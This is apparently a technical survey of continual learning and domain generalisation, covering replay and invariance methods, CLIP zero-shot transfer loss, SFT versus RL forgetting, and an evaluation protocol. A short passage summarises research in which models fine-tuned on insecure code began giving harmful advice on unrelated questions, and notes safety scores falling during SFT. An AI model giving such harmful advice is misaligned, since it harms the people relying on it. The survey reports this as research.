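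The advantage nearly disappeared when Janetzky and colleagues chose different unseen domains for the same three datasets. The best new method, now the ANDMask-based one, averaged 59.8%, compared with 59.3% for the best replay baseline. The CORAL-based method scored 57.9%, slightly below ER-ACE. On Covertype, plain fine-tuning scored only 8.1% in the original unseen area but 49.2% in the new one, the highest of all the methods. The five new methods scored between 36% and 42% there. A 2-point advantage on one choice of unseen domains is therefore weak evidence that a method will do better on another, such as a new hospital.

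### Earlier attempts

Janetzky and colleagues claim too much when they describe their paper as "the first work to develop domain-invariant representation methods" for continual learning. In 2022, Lesort had already combined replay with several methods from domain generalisation, including invariant risk minimisation and GroupDRO, and tested them on sequences of photographs with coloured squares. Javed, White and Bengio had removed unstable features from a stream of examples in 2020, and Alesiani and colleagues had extended invariant risk minimisation to sequences of domains in 2023. Janetzky and colleagues cite none of this work. Their alignment to saved statistics seems to be new, and they tested their methods on a wider range of real data than Lesort did.

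Another early attempt changes the classifier instead of adding a penalty. In *On Generalizing Beyond Domains in Cross-Domain Continual Learning*, Simon, Faraki and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of tasks, each with new classes and images from several domains, and tested them on a domain that no task had used. The network can compare the domains within each task during training, so this setting is easier in that respect than the hospital sequence.

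A standard classifier gives each class c a weight vector w_c and scores an image with features h by the product w_c · h. Simon and colleagues give each class an offset b_c and a matrix L_c, and use the score

‖L_c (h − b_c)‖²

Training adjusts these along with the rest of the network. The matrix can stretch the directions in feature space that matter for a class and shrink those that vary only between domains. It has at most 64 rows, which limits the number of weights. Unlike the methods of Janetzky and colleagues, this one doesn't need images to be labelled by domain.

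To reduce forgetting, Simon and colleagues combine replay with distillation from an old copy of the network. In ordinary distillation the copy stays fixed while the network learns a new task. Here, its weights θ_old gradually follow the current weights θ:

θ_old ← 0.96 θ_old + 0.04 θ

The copy is therefore a running average of the network's recent states, and the network can change more than it could with a fixed copy.

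On Office-Home with ten tasks, the full method's accuracy averaged 68.2% over the four possible unseen domains, compared with 58.5% for GeoDL, the best existing method. Simon and colleagues also report less forgetting, with an average loss of 7.8 points compared with 12.3 for GeoDL. The improvement was smaller on DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, where accuracy on unseen domains was 59.6%, compared with 56.7% for the best existing method.

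The new scores account for most of the improvement on Office-Home, since the method reached 66.9% without distillation. But they may make the classifier more accurate on all domains rather than specifically helping it generalise to unseen ones. Averaged over the same experiments, the full method was 7.9 points more accurate than GeoDL on the source domains and 9.7 points more accurate on the unseen ones. If the method mainly removed domain-specific cues, the gain on unseen domains would probably exceed the gain on source domains by more than this.

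Simon and colleagues also tested two existing domain generalisation methods, ARM and MixStyle, in the same sequences. On Office-Home, both did worse on the unseen domains than ordinary training with replay.

### Creating data that no domain supplied

A penalty can only compare domains that the network has been trained on. Some methods instead create images or features that none of these source domains contain.

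Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, consider a network that has labels only for its first domain and must adapt to each later domain without them. Most adaptation methods do well on a new domain only after they have had time to adapt, so Liu and colleagues designed theirs, RaTP, to do well before it trains on any of that domain's images.

RaTP creates varied training images by passing each image through several tiny untrained networks, then mixing the results with the original. The networks get new random weights for every batch. This changes an image's appearance but usually leaves its content recognisable, so the altered image keeps its label. A tint that predicted the label in the original images would predict it less reliably in the altered ones.

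When an unlabelled domain arrives, RaTP estimates labels for its images. It uses the most confident half of the network's predictions to calculate a centre for each class, then selects the images closest to each centre and labels every image according to its nearest neighbours among those selected. Training pulls each image's features towards the classifier's current and previous weight vectors for its class and away from the features of images in other classes. Distillation from the previous network and a memory of 200 images limit forgetting.

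Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on each domain at every stage before the network trained on that domain, and at every stage after the network had moved on to another. For each measure, the table compares RaTP with the best of 12 other methods. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Sequence | Before training, best other (%) | Before training, RaTP (%) | After later training, best other (%) | After later training, RaTP (%) |
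|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MNIST first | 62.3 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| Digits, USPS first | 65.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 82.8 |
| PACS, photographs first | 56.5 | 62.6 | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| PACS, sketches first | 62.0 | 73.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| DomainNet | 35.4 | 41.5 | 48.5 | 53.7 |

RaTP did best on both measures in every sequence. The retention results are somewhat inflated for all the methods, because Liu and colleagues tested the later domains on the same images they had used for adaptation, although the networks never received the true labels. The accuracies measured before training are not affected.

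RaTP performed considerably worse without the random images, and adding them to three other methods improved those methods' performance. These results make the random images promising for the hospital sequence, since they require no images from earlier hospitals. However, random colour changes could also destroy information that a pathologist would use, and tests on digits and sketches can't measure how serious this would be.

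Yan and colleagues' method, DoT, creates features instead of images. In their benchmarks, some classes are missing from some domains, so a network can learn to associate each domain with the classes that appear in it. DoT breaks this link by producing features for the missing combinations, such as a 7 in the style of a house number.

DoT relies on a finding by Yan and colleagues that, in a pretrained vision transformer, features from the middle layers separate the domains well, while those from the final layer mainly separate the classes. After each task, DoT stores a mean and covariance of the final-layer features for each class, along with 16 samples of features from all the layers for each domain. A small attention module then combines a final-layer feature from one class with the stored features from one domain, and is trained to make the result resemble both that class and that domain.

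DoT then retrains the network's output layer on the stored and combined features, which cover every pairing of class and domain. It discards the attention module afterwards and trains a new one after the next task. Adding DoT to SLCA increased training time on digits from about 40 to 42 minutes.

On the digits benchmark, DoT raised SLCA's accuracy from 83% to 88% on the tasks' own domains and from 41% to 53% on the other source domains. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on a domain that no task had used, although SLCA's result there varied by more than 13 points between runs. Forgetting hardly changed, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from better generalisation.

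DoT did not always help on unfamiliar combinations. When Yan and colleagues added it to L2P on the same benchmark, accuracy on the tasks' own domains rose from 44% to 82%, but accuracy on the other source domains fell from 31% to 24%. Adding DoT also introduced a step that retrains the output layer, which L2P had lacked, and this retraining may have strengthened the link between digits and domains. In the hospital sequence, every hospital supplies both tumour and normal images, so DoT has no missing combinations to fill in and might help less.

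### When hospitals cannot share images

Janetzky and colleagues cite hospitals that cannot share data as one motivation for their work, but their full methods store up to 5,000 images from earlier hospitals. The naive versions store only summaries, so the Camelyon17 results show how much a developer would lose by storing no images.

| Method | Stores images from earlier hospitals | Accuracy at the fifth hospital (%) |
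|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | No | 86.9 |
| CORAL, naive version | No | 90.1 |
| MMD, naive version | No | 90.7 |
| EWC | No | 90.7 |
| ER-ACE | Yes | 90.3 |
| AGEM | Yes | 91.0 |
| CORAL, full version | Yes | 91.7 |

The best method without stored images comes within 1 point of the best method with them, and ordinary replay has no advantage over EWC. On this dataset, replay does not provide the large benefit it provides on average over the six datasets, perhaps because training on four source hospitals already lets fine-tuning do fairly well. Fine-tuning's accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the gap between it and the other methods is uncertain.

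Replay is also used in medical segmentation, where a network outlines organs or lesions. A 2025 method by Xu and colleagues trains on one site after another, replays earlier data and aligns the gradients from different sites. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDG-Net* that privacy rules often prevent such replay, and propose a method that uses only the source data available in a single round of training.

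CoDG-Net creates new images from that data. A Fourier transform splits an image into an amplitude spectrum, which mostly determines contrast and brightness, and a phase spectrum, which mostly determines the shapes. A diffusion model generates a new amplitude spectrum, which CoDG-Net combines with the original phase spectrum. The resulting image could have come from a different scanner, but the anatomy is the same, so the experts' outline still applies. This is a more cautious way to vary images than RaTP's random networks, because it explicitly preserves the shapes.

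The network has two branches, one to outline the organ or lesion in the altered image and one to restore the image's original appearance. The branches exchange information only at layers where their features are moving towards each other during training, to limit how much the restoration task interferes with the outlining. Song and colleagues report more accurate outlines at unseen sites than earlier methods, whether training used one source site or several, and less forgetting on the source data.

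However, "forgetting" has an unusual meaning in the work on CoDG-Net. It refers to the accuracy a network loses on its source data when training also prepares it for other sites. CoDG-Net trains only once, so training on a later hospital's data can't overwrite what it learned from an earlier one. In the coloured digits, a network that switched from colour to shape would likewise lose an average of 10 points on the source domains, while gaining 65 in the test domain, where the colours are reversed. CoDG-Net's results suggest that restoring the original appearance can reduce this loss, but they don't show how well the network would retain what it learned from the first hospital after training at a second.

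## Pretrained vision and language models

For a new use, developers usually take a large model already trained on a vast and varied collection of images or text and fine-tune it on their own data. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the model learned only in pretraining, and tests on the developer's own domains won't reveal the damage.

### What pretraining changes

The accuracy matrix has one column for each source domain. For a pretrained model, it would need a column for everything the model learned in pretraining, and nobody has a complete list. CLIP, a vision-language model, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The pairs are private, so developers can't replay them or hold some out for testing. Researchers instead use public benchmarks as samples of a model's general ability.

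Unseen domains are also hard to verify, because a developer who can't inspect the pretraining data can't rule out that it contained the test images or close copies. Even a model tested zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning on any examples of the task, may therefore have seen the task during pretraining. Partly for this reason, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested language models on card games whose rules they could alter.

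Retention and transfer also partly overlap in pretrained models. Suppose CLIP can already recognise car models, and a developer fine-tunes it on photographs of aircraft. A later test on cars measures both how much the model has kept from pretraining and how well it does on a domain outside the fine-tuning data. The overlap is incomplete because a test of old abilities does not measure whether skills learned during fine-tuning carry over to other tasks.

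Large pretrained models seem to forget less than small ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that language models go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage erased the last. It attributes this retention partly to scale, because the gradients of different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular in wider networks. By the earlier approximation, near-perpendicular gradients limit transfer as well as interference. The essay likewise finds that current language models are weakest at using what they already know to master a new domain efficiently.

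### Zero-shot transfer loss in CLIP

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the class whose sentence has the most similar vector. It can be tested on any classes that someone can name, so the entries above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix are informative even when every task brings new classes. An ordinary classifier would perform at chance on classes it had not yet been trained on.

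Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on 11 image datasets in turn. The datasets have 1,201 classes in total and include aircraft, flowers, food, handwritten digits and cars. At test time, the model received the list of classes for the relevant dataset. Zheng and colleagues report three scores:

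- Transfer is the average of the entries above the diagonal. They first average each dataset's accuracy over all the stages before the model trained on it, then average over datasets.
- Average is the mean of all entries in the matrix.
- Last is the mean of the final row, which is the same as final average accuracy.

| Method | Transfer (%) | Average (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
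| Sequential fine-tuning | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
| LwF | 56.9 | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| LwF-VR | 57.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 52.3 | 60.7 | 77.7 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| ZSCL without weight penalty | 62.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

Sequential fine-tuning raised final accuracy on the 11 datasets by 12 points, but lowered accuracy by almost 25 points on datasets the model had not yet trained on. Training on just the first dataset, which covers aircraft, reduced accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, from 88.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy at identifying car models was 64.7% before any fine-tuning and averaged 20.5% over the nine stages before the model trained on cars.

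Existing methods rank differently on Transfer and Last. iCaRL, which replays images from earlier tasks, has a Last score 5.5 points higher than LwF's but a Transfer score 6.5 points lower. Replaying aircraft images helps the model remember aircraft but does little to preserve its knowledge of cars. Across the five methods other than ZSCL, the correlation between Transfer and Last is about −0.5. Including both versions of ZSCL changes it to about +0.6, so a method can do well on both if it protects the right knowledge. Seven methods are too few for either correlation to support a much stronger conclusion.

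Zheng and colleagues propose ZSCL, which replaces CLIP's private pretraining data with a reference set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs and a collection of unrelated captions. The photographs need no labels or matching captions. During fine-tuning, a distillation loss penalises changes from the original CLIP in the similarity between each photograph and each caption. ZSCL also penalises changes to the weights and averages the weights from different points in training. In one comparison, sentences made of random words worked nearly as well as real captions, with Transfer scores of 58.7% and 58.9%. Variety in the images mattered more. A reference set with one class of image gave 53.1%, compared with 56.8% for 1,000 classes.

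Imitating the original CLIP gave better results than imitating the model from the previous task, which is the approach many continual learning methods take. Transfer was 56.8% instead of 53.9%, and Last was 83.0% instead of 80.7%. Keeping the pretrained features therefore helped with the new datasets as well as the old abilities. The weight penalty, by contrast, raised Transfer by 5.9 points but lowered Last by 0.9.

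Transfer has the same weakness as the forward transfer score of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. It uses nothing from the final row, because after the eleventh dataset there are none left to test the finished model's zero-shot ability. A high Transfer score shows that the model kept this ability for most of the sequence, but a developer would need a twelfth dataset to check whether it survived the last update.

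### Learning from examples and from rewards

Developers mostly fine-tune language models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find a route through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated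 the rules in force. Chu and colleagues also tested the model with cards of a different colour and in a different city.

The model first received some SFT, then either more SFT or RL, with equal amounts of computation for each. The two rows on directions give the accuracy of individual steps.

| What changed in the test | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
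| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved performance in every row and SFT reduced it. The starting model could already follow the new directions, so SFT's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the kind of loss on an unseen domain that Fᵤ measures. But RL gained only about 3 points on the altered card values, so "generalises" somewhat overstates those results.

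Several groups then looked for the cause of SFT's failure to generalise. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of it to prompts that never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". A Qwen model trained on example moves solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none of those in which the prompt renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. When Lin and colleagues scored its answers to the renamed prompts by the old commands, it solved 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was not following the new instructions.

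The fixed wording works like a domain-specific cue, and testing on held-out puzzles with the same wording can't reveal that the model relies on it. When Lin and colleagues gave the commands random names in each training example, success with the numbered commands rose from 0% to 89%, while success on ordinary puzzles fell only from 98% to 91%. When they also added worked reasoning to the examples, the model scored 98% with numbered commands and 100% on ordinary puzzles, compared with 69% and 90% for the model trained with RL.

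This is good evidence that the training data caused the original failure, but weaker evidence that SFT beats RL. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model that had been trained with RL on each task. They also chose which checkpoints to report by average score on all the tests, including the altered puzzles, so those puzzles were not strictly unseen.

Out-of-domain accuracy also depends on when in training it is measured. Jin and colleagues repeated Chu and colleagues' card game experiment and tested the model throughout SFT. Accuracy with the altered card values peaked early and then declined, even though accuracy on the original game kept rising and the loss on held-out games kept falling. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from an intermediate stage of SFT, and accuracy rarely exceeded the early peak. Anyone who compares the model before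 and after RL, starting from a point after the peak, will therefore mistake recovered generalisation for new generalisation.

The same pattern appeared in a more ordinary pipeline, with SFT on worked solutions from the Open-R1 project followed by RL on mathematics problems. The "other benchmarks" column averages six tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and safety. The safety column shows one of these tests separately.

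| Model and stage | Mathematics (%) | Other benchmarks (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, best stage of SFT for other benchmarks | 59.7 | 55.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, end of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after RL | 62.9 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, best stage of SFT for other benchmarks | 48.5 | 46.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, end of SFT | 51.0 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after RL | 50.8 | 43.6 | 62.5 |

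A developer who watched only the mathematics scores would have trained past the best stage in both cases. The best stage looks slightly better than it is, because Jin and colleagues chose it using the same benchmarks they report.

Out-of-domain performance doesn't always peak early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models trained on long worked solutions, their scores in other domains fell at first, then recovered and improved as training continued. It concludes that some reported failures of SFT came from stopping training too soon. Together, the two results are a strong argument against judging either kind of training by one checkpoint.

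### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Chu and colleagues tested new versions of the trained task, while Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested old abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. As performance on the new task improved, the old abilities hardly changed with RL but declined substantially with SFT, most of all after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same contrast.

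Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and π(y|x) the probability after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σᵧ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

averaged over questions from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from old tasks, which is a great advantage when the pretraining data is private.

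To study this in detail, they used a small network that labels handwritten digits and counts as correct if its label has the right parity, so a 4 labelled as a 2 is correct. Suppose that for some image of a 4, the original network gives probability 0.4 to the label 4, 0.1 to the label 2 and 0.5 to odd digits. RL rewards both even labels, so it can reach perfect accuracy by doubling their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their proportions the same. SFT on examples that label every even digit as 2 would give that label a probability of 1. Both solutions are always correct, but the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log 2 (0.69) for the first and log 10 (2.30) for the second.

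Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). In their experiments, the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), predicted forgetting slightly better. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²) in the digit network and 71% in the language models. Models trained by SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than models trained by RL, so RL's advantage comes from the answers a model trains on and not from the use of rewards itself.

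Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again found that SFT learned faster and forgot more than RL, this time on science questions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but KL divergence did not fully predict the forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether greater divergence came with more forgetting in two larger models. It did on one dataset, but the relation was often reversed on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six results, so they cast doubt on a general law but do not refute it.

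### Whether the method that forgets less transfers better

*RL's Razor* measures the new task only on held-out examples of that task, so it can't show whether better retention comes with better transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, then tested it on other kinds of reasoning (such as programming, planning and medical questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation). For SFT, a larger Qwen model generated the example answers, either with or without its long "thinking" text. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores, because the paper's own averages for other reasoning contain errors.

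| Training | Mathematics (%) | Other reasoning (%) | Non-reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL did best in every column, so here the method that best kept old abilities also transferred best. But SFT with thinking gained 15 points on other reasoning tasks and lost 25 on non-reasoning tasks. Anyone who tested only one of these groups would conclude either that SFT transfers well or that it destroys general ability.

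Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain on mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, this index is 80% for RL and 742% for SFT without thinking, although RL's scores are higher. SFT without thinking barely improved at mathematics, so the denominator is small. Its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, which dominates the numerator. Part of that rise may come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

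The starting model matters as much as the training method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT the same RL training on mathematics. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. SFT on a Qwen model's solutions lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics, but raised Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on some tests of knowledge and planning. The SFT-trained Qwen model also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

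Cheng and colleagues explain this by supposing that a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, in proportion to how often the model already used it, whereas SFT strengthens only those in its training examples. If a new task needs a strategy that training has suppressed, performance falls. When they compared solutions to 240 questions, the RL model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model.

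This narrowing may not show up in ordinary accuracy. After RL, models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised both first-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most comparisons give SFT too little data. RL generates eight answers to each problem, while SFT usually trains on one. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, RL on mathematics raised the average on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem scored lower. SFT with as many answers as RL, about 138,000, matched RL. When 90% of those answers came from the RL model and 10% from a stronger model, SFT did better than RL. About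 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but Hou and colleagues suggest that they still contained useful steps.

The best version of SFT therefore required running RL first. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, where SFT on an RL model's answers had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

Some scores in this literature may measure answer format as much as ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Hou and colleagues report 9.2% for Qwen2.5-7B before training and 1.1% after SFT on a stronger model's answers. Jin and colleagues report about 66% for the same base model after their own SFT. The training data differed, but a gap that large suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in Hou and colleagues' tests. Forgetting how to present an answer is a real loss, but a much smaller one than forgetting the knowledge needed to answer.

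In most of these comparisons, RL retains more than ordinary SFT and transfers better, but this doesn't show that retention causes the transfer. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the earlier formula for gradients. SFT improved results outside the training domain on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gradients of training and outside data mostly agreed, and worsened them on two Qwen models, where the agreement was weaker and sometimes reversed. In the same experiments, a variant of SFT called DFT lost slightly less outside the training domain on the Qwen models, but, like the invented method C, it did so because it had learned the training task less well.

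### Damage outside the training task

A model's score on a held-out test can improve while its behaviour changes in areas that nobody thought to test. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer questions about nutrition. When instructed to acknowledge queries unrelated to food, the model did so 99.6% of the time before training and 10.7% afterwards. A test set containing only food questions could not have revealed this drop. Across all the models in the study, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points.

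Safety can decline in the same way. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, continuing SFT past the best stage raised the 7B model's mathematics score by 2.8 points and lowered its safety score by 4.4. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also found that reasoning improved across domains while safety got worse, so good transfer on one kind of task does not guarantee good transfer on another.

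Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on a seemingly narrow set of programming examples in which the code had security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The models then sometimes gave harmful advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Testing on held-out programming examples would have shown only that the models had learned to write insecure code. A standard forgetting score could also miss the change, because a model can still answer factual questions correctly while its advice becomes harmful.

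### What forgetting scores leave out

Continual learning is usually evaluated by testing the model again on every earlier task. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on an October 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, describes this as often infeasible for large pretrained models. Thorough benchmarks can take more resources to run than the fine-tuning itself, and they still cover only a small part of what a model can do.

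The participants want smaller sets of tests that preserve broad coverage, and ways to infer from changes in a model's weights or internal features which knowledge is at risk. Making such inferences may prove difficult. In the digit network of *RL's Razor*, measures of weight change explained 34–58% of the variation in forgetting and changes in internal features explained 52–55%, while changes in the network's outputs on the new task explained much more.

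Averages also treat all losses alike. The report distinguishes forgotten facts, weaker reasoning and changes in core behaviour, whose importance depends on the application. For the nutrition assistant, failing to recognise an unrelated question could matter more than losing a few points on a history test. Joost van de Weijer, one of the organisers, used the term "open-world forgetting" for losses that can occur anywhere in a model's knowledge. He reported such losses in image generators even after very small updates.

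Kanan calls minimising forgetting "the wrong goal" and would instead maximise retained competence and forward transfer for each unit of computation. But researchers would still need to measure these two separately, because Zheng and colleagues show that a method can improve one while worsening the other.

Training on data in chronological order raises a different difficulty, because some old knowledge should change. Mundt described training language models on 250 years of books, a period in which changes in language and society make some knowledge outdated. If a model trained on recent books stops giving an answer that was correct in 1850, this counts as forgetting on a test based on the older books, but may count as an improvement on a test based on later ones. An average over all periods would combine the two. The seminar also discussed CoPeP, a benchmark for protein models, which are trained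 on databases that biologists keep updating. On this benchmark, continued pretraining could predict protein sequences better than conventional training, and several continual learning methods did better still.

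## How to evaluate retention and transfer together

A developer can measure retention and transfer in the same training runs by adding a column for the unseen domain to the accuracy matrix. The results are trustworthy only if the developer keeps the test data separate, repeats the runs and chooses the settings without using the test results.

### A protocol

For the tumour network, with four source hospitals and a fifth that supplies no training images, the protocol has six steps:

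1. Fix the classes, the source hospitals and their order before training. This rules out trying several orders and reporting only the best one.
2. Divide each source hospital's data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Use the validation sets to choose settings and the test sets to fill the accuracy matrix. This stops memorised examples, or settings that happen to suit the validation data, from inflating in-domain accuracy.
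3. Lock away the data from at least one unseen hospital, and check that it contains no patients from the source hospitals. This rules out leakage from the unseen hospital into training or model selection.
4. Train on the hospitals in order and save the network after each one. When all training has finished, test every saved network on every hospital. The full matrix distinguishes a network that has lost an ability from one that never had it. Testing at the end also means that the results cannot influence when to stop.
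5. Repeat the whole procedure with other orders, random seeds and choices of unseen hospital. This shows whether the result depends on one of them.
6. Do the same for sequential fine-tuning, plain replay and joint training, trying as many settings for each as for the new method. This rules out crediting the method with a gain that comes from extra tuning or from stored images.

A test domain can seem unseen even though it reuses examples from training. The usual rotated-digits dataset makes every domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits, so a network tested on an unseen angle has already trained on those digits at other angles. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) identified this problem and gave each domain its own digits.

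The fifth step can require many training runs. With five hospitals, there are five choices of unseen hospital and 24 possible orders for the other four, so three seeds would require 360 training sequences for each method. A developer can reduce this to 60 by using only four orders per choice, arranged so that each training hospital occupies each position once. The developer also needs to search for settings separately for each choice of unseen hospital, because the previously unseen hospital now supplies training data.

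Repeating only the final training run would miss some of the random variation in the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven datasets and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Their error bars therefore include the chance that a method did well because its search happened to find good settings.

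Comparing a method with fine-tuning shows whether it helps at all, and comparing it with plain replay shows how much of the benefit comes from storing images. Joint training shows whether a failure was caused by training on the tasks in sequence. In the disjoint variant of ConCon, for example, joint training did no better than guessing on unconfounded images, so no method for preventing forgetting could have solved the problem.

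Baselines need as much care as the new method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ordinary joint training a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, its average accuracy on unseen domains was higher than the best published result on four standard datasets. When tested under the same conditions, none of the eight specialised methods beat it by more than 1 point on average.

### Why one unseen domain is not enough

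When Janetzky and colleagues changed the unseen domains on three datasets, the best invariance method's advantage over the best replay baseline almost vanished (59.8% against 59.3%). Of the 13 methods tested both times, the CORAL-based one fell from first to eighth and the Fishr-based one rose from eighth to third.

The changes within each dataset are even larger than those in the averages. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' results on the original and new unseen domains, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the methods ranked in the same order on both.

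| Dataset | Original unseen domain | New unseen domain | Rank correlation | Best method, original | Best method, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 75 degrees | 0 degrees | 0.82 | CORAL-based | Fishr-based |
| CIFAR10C | Pixelation, compression and others | Brightness and contrast | 0.21 | STAR | FDR |
| Covertype | Cache la Poudre | Rawah | −0.26 | CORAL-based | Sequential fine-tuning |

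On all three datasets, the best method changed when the unseen domain changed. On rotated digits, testing on either unseen domain would still have separated the good methods from the bad ones. On Covertype, a developer who tested only on Rawah would have chosen fine-tuning, which was one of the two worst methods on Cache la Poudre. The ANDMask-based method scored 40.4% and 43.7% on the two areas, giving it the highest minimum and the highest average of the 13 methods. Changing the unseen domain also changes the training sequence, so some of the change in ranking may come from the new source domains rather than the new test.

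More random seeds cannot replace more unseen domains. Ten seeds would give a precise estimate of fine-tuning's accuracy on Rawah, but would not measure its accuracy on Cache la Poudre. Even five hospitals give limited evidence. If two methods were equally good and the results at each hospital were independent, one or the other would still win at all five one time in 16. The results are not fully independent, because any two of the training sequences share three hospitals.

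### Model selection

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty and the number of training steps. Before 2020, many papers on domain generalisation did not explain how they had chosen theirs, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their software, DomainBed, compares three rules:

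- Pool the validation data from all source domains and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on it.
- Withhold each source domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the withheld domains. Then retrain on all the source domains.
- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data from the unseen domain. Researchers call this oracle selection.

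The coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization* show how much the rule can matter. Colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one source domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the unseen domain. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain.

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary joint training (%) | Invariant risk minimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation data | 10.0 | 10.1 |
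| Each source domain withheld in turn | 10.0 | 10.0 |
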